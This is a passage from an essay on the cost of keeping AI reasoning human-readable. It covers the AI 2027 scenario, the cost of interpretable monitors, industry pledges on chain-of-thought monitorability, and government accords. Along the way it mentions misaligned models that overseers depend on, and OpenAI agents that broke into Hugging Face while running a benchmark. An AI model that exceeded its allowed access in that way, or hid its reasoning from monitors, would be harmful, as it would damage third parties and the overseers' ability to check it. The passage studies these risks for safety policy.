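The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a lab accepting the penalty at about this point. The fictional company OpenBrain has the leading AI, Agent-4, whose reasoning people cannot read. The company goes back to a design that reasons in English and builds Safer-1, which is misaligned but controllable because people can read its reasoning. Researchers study that reasoning to see which intended goals Safer-1 has adopted, then use the same design to train an aligned successor, Safer-2.

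The return to readable reasoning is temporary. Safer-3 has a more advanced design, like Agent-4's, whose reasoning Safer-2 can read but people can't. Each later system oversees the next. The story also suggests spending a larger share of compute on alignment training, for example 40% instead of 1%. That leaves 60% for everything else instead of 99%, so a lab would need 1.65 times as much total compute to do the same amount of other work.

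This is a story, so it isn't evidence that the plan would work. One critic argued in 2025 that models reasoning in English would never become good enough to do the research. At the time, the best models could do software tasks that take a person about two hours. The critic extrapolated from their progress and estimated that a superhuman programmer would need more training text than exists. That argument looks much weaker now, because models that still write out much of their reasoning can do jobs that take a person a day or more.

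The critic also objected that the ending depends on optimistic assumptions about alignment, and this still holds. Once Safer-3 arrives, people have to rely on Safer-2's account of what Safer-3 is thinking. If they misjudged Safer-2, that mistake will affect every later check. Written reasoning in real models is also becoming less readable, which is a problem for the plan because a lab might find that the readable design it wants to go back to is no longer very readable.

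### Paying on part of the work

Leike's 10% limit applies to products that compete for customers. For AI that does alignment research, he thinks a tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable. If alignment work for a new model took compute worth 1% of the model's development cost, a tax of 1,000% would raise this to 11%, which a lab could probably afford. Multiplying the cost by 100 would raise it to 100%, as much as developing the model itself, which is acceptable only if the work needs less compute to begin with or solves the problem permanently. Leike also warns that delay still matters, because alignment research has to keep up with capabilities.

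*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* extends this idea to any dangerous task. If 0.1% of an AI system's actions carry the catastrophic risk, and a lab uses a method that costs 100 times as much for only those actions, the total cost rises from 1 to 0.999 + 0.1, an increase of about 10%. The post compares this to a company that lets only a few trusted employees use its bank account and makes everyone else send them requests.

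A lab may have difficulty knowing which actions are dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be running a benchmark, which a lab might easily have classed as routine. If the lab misclassifies half of the dangerous actions, using an interpretable model for the rest can prevent at most half of the harm. An opaque model may also prepare the information that the interpretable one acts on. Restricting what the opaque model can do is therefore better than trying to predict what it will do, just as a company restricts what its employees can do instead of guessing which ones are thieves.

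A lab can also use a small interpretable model to check a larger opaque one. Suppose an ordinary checker uses 1% as much compute as the main model. An interpretable checker that needs ten times as much compute as the ordinary one would add 10% to the main model's compute if it checked everything. One that needs a hundred times as much would add 100%, though the lab could reduce this by checking only a sample. The checker must also be capable enough to recognise a harmful plan, which limits how much ability the lab can give up for interpretability.

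A lab can also build an interpretable model solely for research, as Leo Gao hopes to do with a sparse network at the level of GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations. A hundredfold penalty would raise this to about 1.5 times the estimate for GPT-4, and a thousandfold penalty to about 1.5 times the estimate for GPT-4.5. Better algorithms since 2020 should lower both figures. A leading lab could pay for such a model without slowing its products much, but the findings might not hold for larger models.

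### What labs have promised

The main industry advice on readable reasoning does not address how large a penalty a lab should accept. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers prefer designs that need written text for long chains of reasoning, "all else equal", until interpretability methods offer similar insight. All else is equal only when there is no penalty, so a lab can follow this advice and still switch to an opaque design as soon as one performs better.

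Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that, after the report that GPT-6 Astra runs its layers repeatedly, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki did not deny the repeated layers and said that Astra's depth, meaning how much it can compute in sequence before it has to write something down, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

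That figure is reassuring about the design but is a less reliable guide to the model's abilities, since Astra solves much harder mathematics problems without writing out its steps than earlier models did. Some researchers also object to even small steps in this direction, because they want a norm that no company trades readable reasoning for performance. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that the report, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

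OpenAI has its own reason to protect readable reasoning. It describes monitorability as "a core pillar" of its safety cases, the arguments it makes for why a system is safe. If its models become harder to monitor, as it expects, it will need something else to support those arguments. Pachocki also calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026).

Outsiders currently have few ways to check such promises. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much reading the reasoning helps them do so. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all four. Redwood Research wants companies to report regularly how much reasoning their model designs allow outside the text, and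 to have an outside party verify the reports.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs also endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026, even at a cost. A slower pace would leave more time for interpretable methods, but a lab can slow down and still train opaque models. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that putting the agreement into practice would be harder than reaching it.

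### What governments ask for

Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that companies should have: internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

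The companies have since agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for the controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

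The four layers and the deadlines don't specify how a company must train its models or how interpretable they must be. The accord is also voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord could still encourage interpretable methods indirectly. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should monitor models' alignment in critical areas, and an auditor may struggle to confirm that these controls work if nobody can follow a model's reasoning. The January standards could include a minimum level of monitorability, but the companies will write those standards themselves.

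Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed one bill, the FRONTIER Act, in September. The revised bill would let the government evaluate models and block dangerous ones, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. A lab could presumably use any training method unless the government judged the resulting model dangerous. Rubio-Licht also reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, and these tests would also apply to the finished model.

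The European Union comes closest to addressing readable reasoning, since its code of practice covers reports on monitorability, as Constantin notes. But a developer can meet a reporting duty even if its new model is harder to monitor than the last one, as long as it reports the change.

### What a shared rule would change

If every serious rival accepts the same penalty, no lab loses its lead by accepting it. The added harm from rivals drops out of the formula, and in the worked example the right-hand side falls from 0.29% of *H* to 0.10%. A lab with a fragile lead, which should refuse the penalty if acting alone, should now accept it. Customers also can't leave for a cheaper opaque model. Leike similarly writes that companies in a highly competitive market can't afford significant taxes unless someone enforces alignment standards on all of them.

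Some penalties aren't worth accepting even under a shared rule. A tenfold penalty would delay everyone's models by 10 to 15 months, and *C* would then include the benefits to medicine, science and business lost during the delay. That loss would be too large to accept for a method that adds little to what inspection already reveals.

Each lab also needs to know that the others are complying, since a lab that cheats gains the most when all the others have slowed down. Outsiders could verify labs' reports on model design, as Redwood Research suggests. One proposal for an agreement between the United States and China would go much further and make nearly all AI research public as it happens. If a lab then developed an opaque but more powerful way of reasoning, its rivals would get the method immediately, so the lab would have little reason to develop one. If governments audited labs privately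 instead, the lab could keep its advantage and would have an incentive to persuade the auditors that the method was safe.

Armstrong and colleagues, however, find that teams in their model take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. They also say that teams could agree to take more precautions than in an open race, and that secrecy makes such agreements harder to reach. Publicity is therefore probably helpful if a rule binds the labs and harmful if they are still racing.

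The rule also has to cover enough developers. If six American companies agreed to use interpretable methods, the penalty they could accept would depend on their lead over everyone outside the agreement. Publishing their research would shorten that lead. If effective compute grows 15.6-fold a year and published algorithms cut the lead from twelve months to six, the largest penalty the companies could accept together would fall from about 16-fold to about 4-fold.
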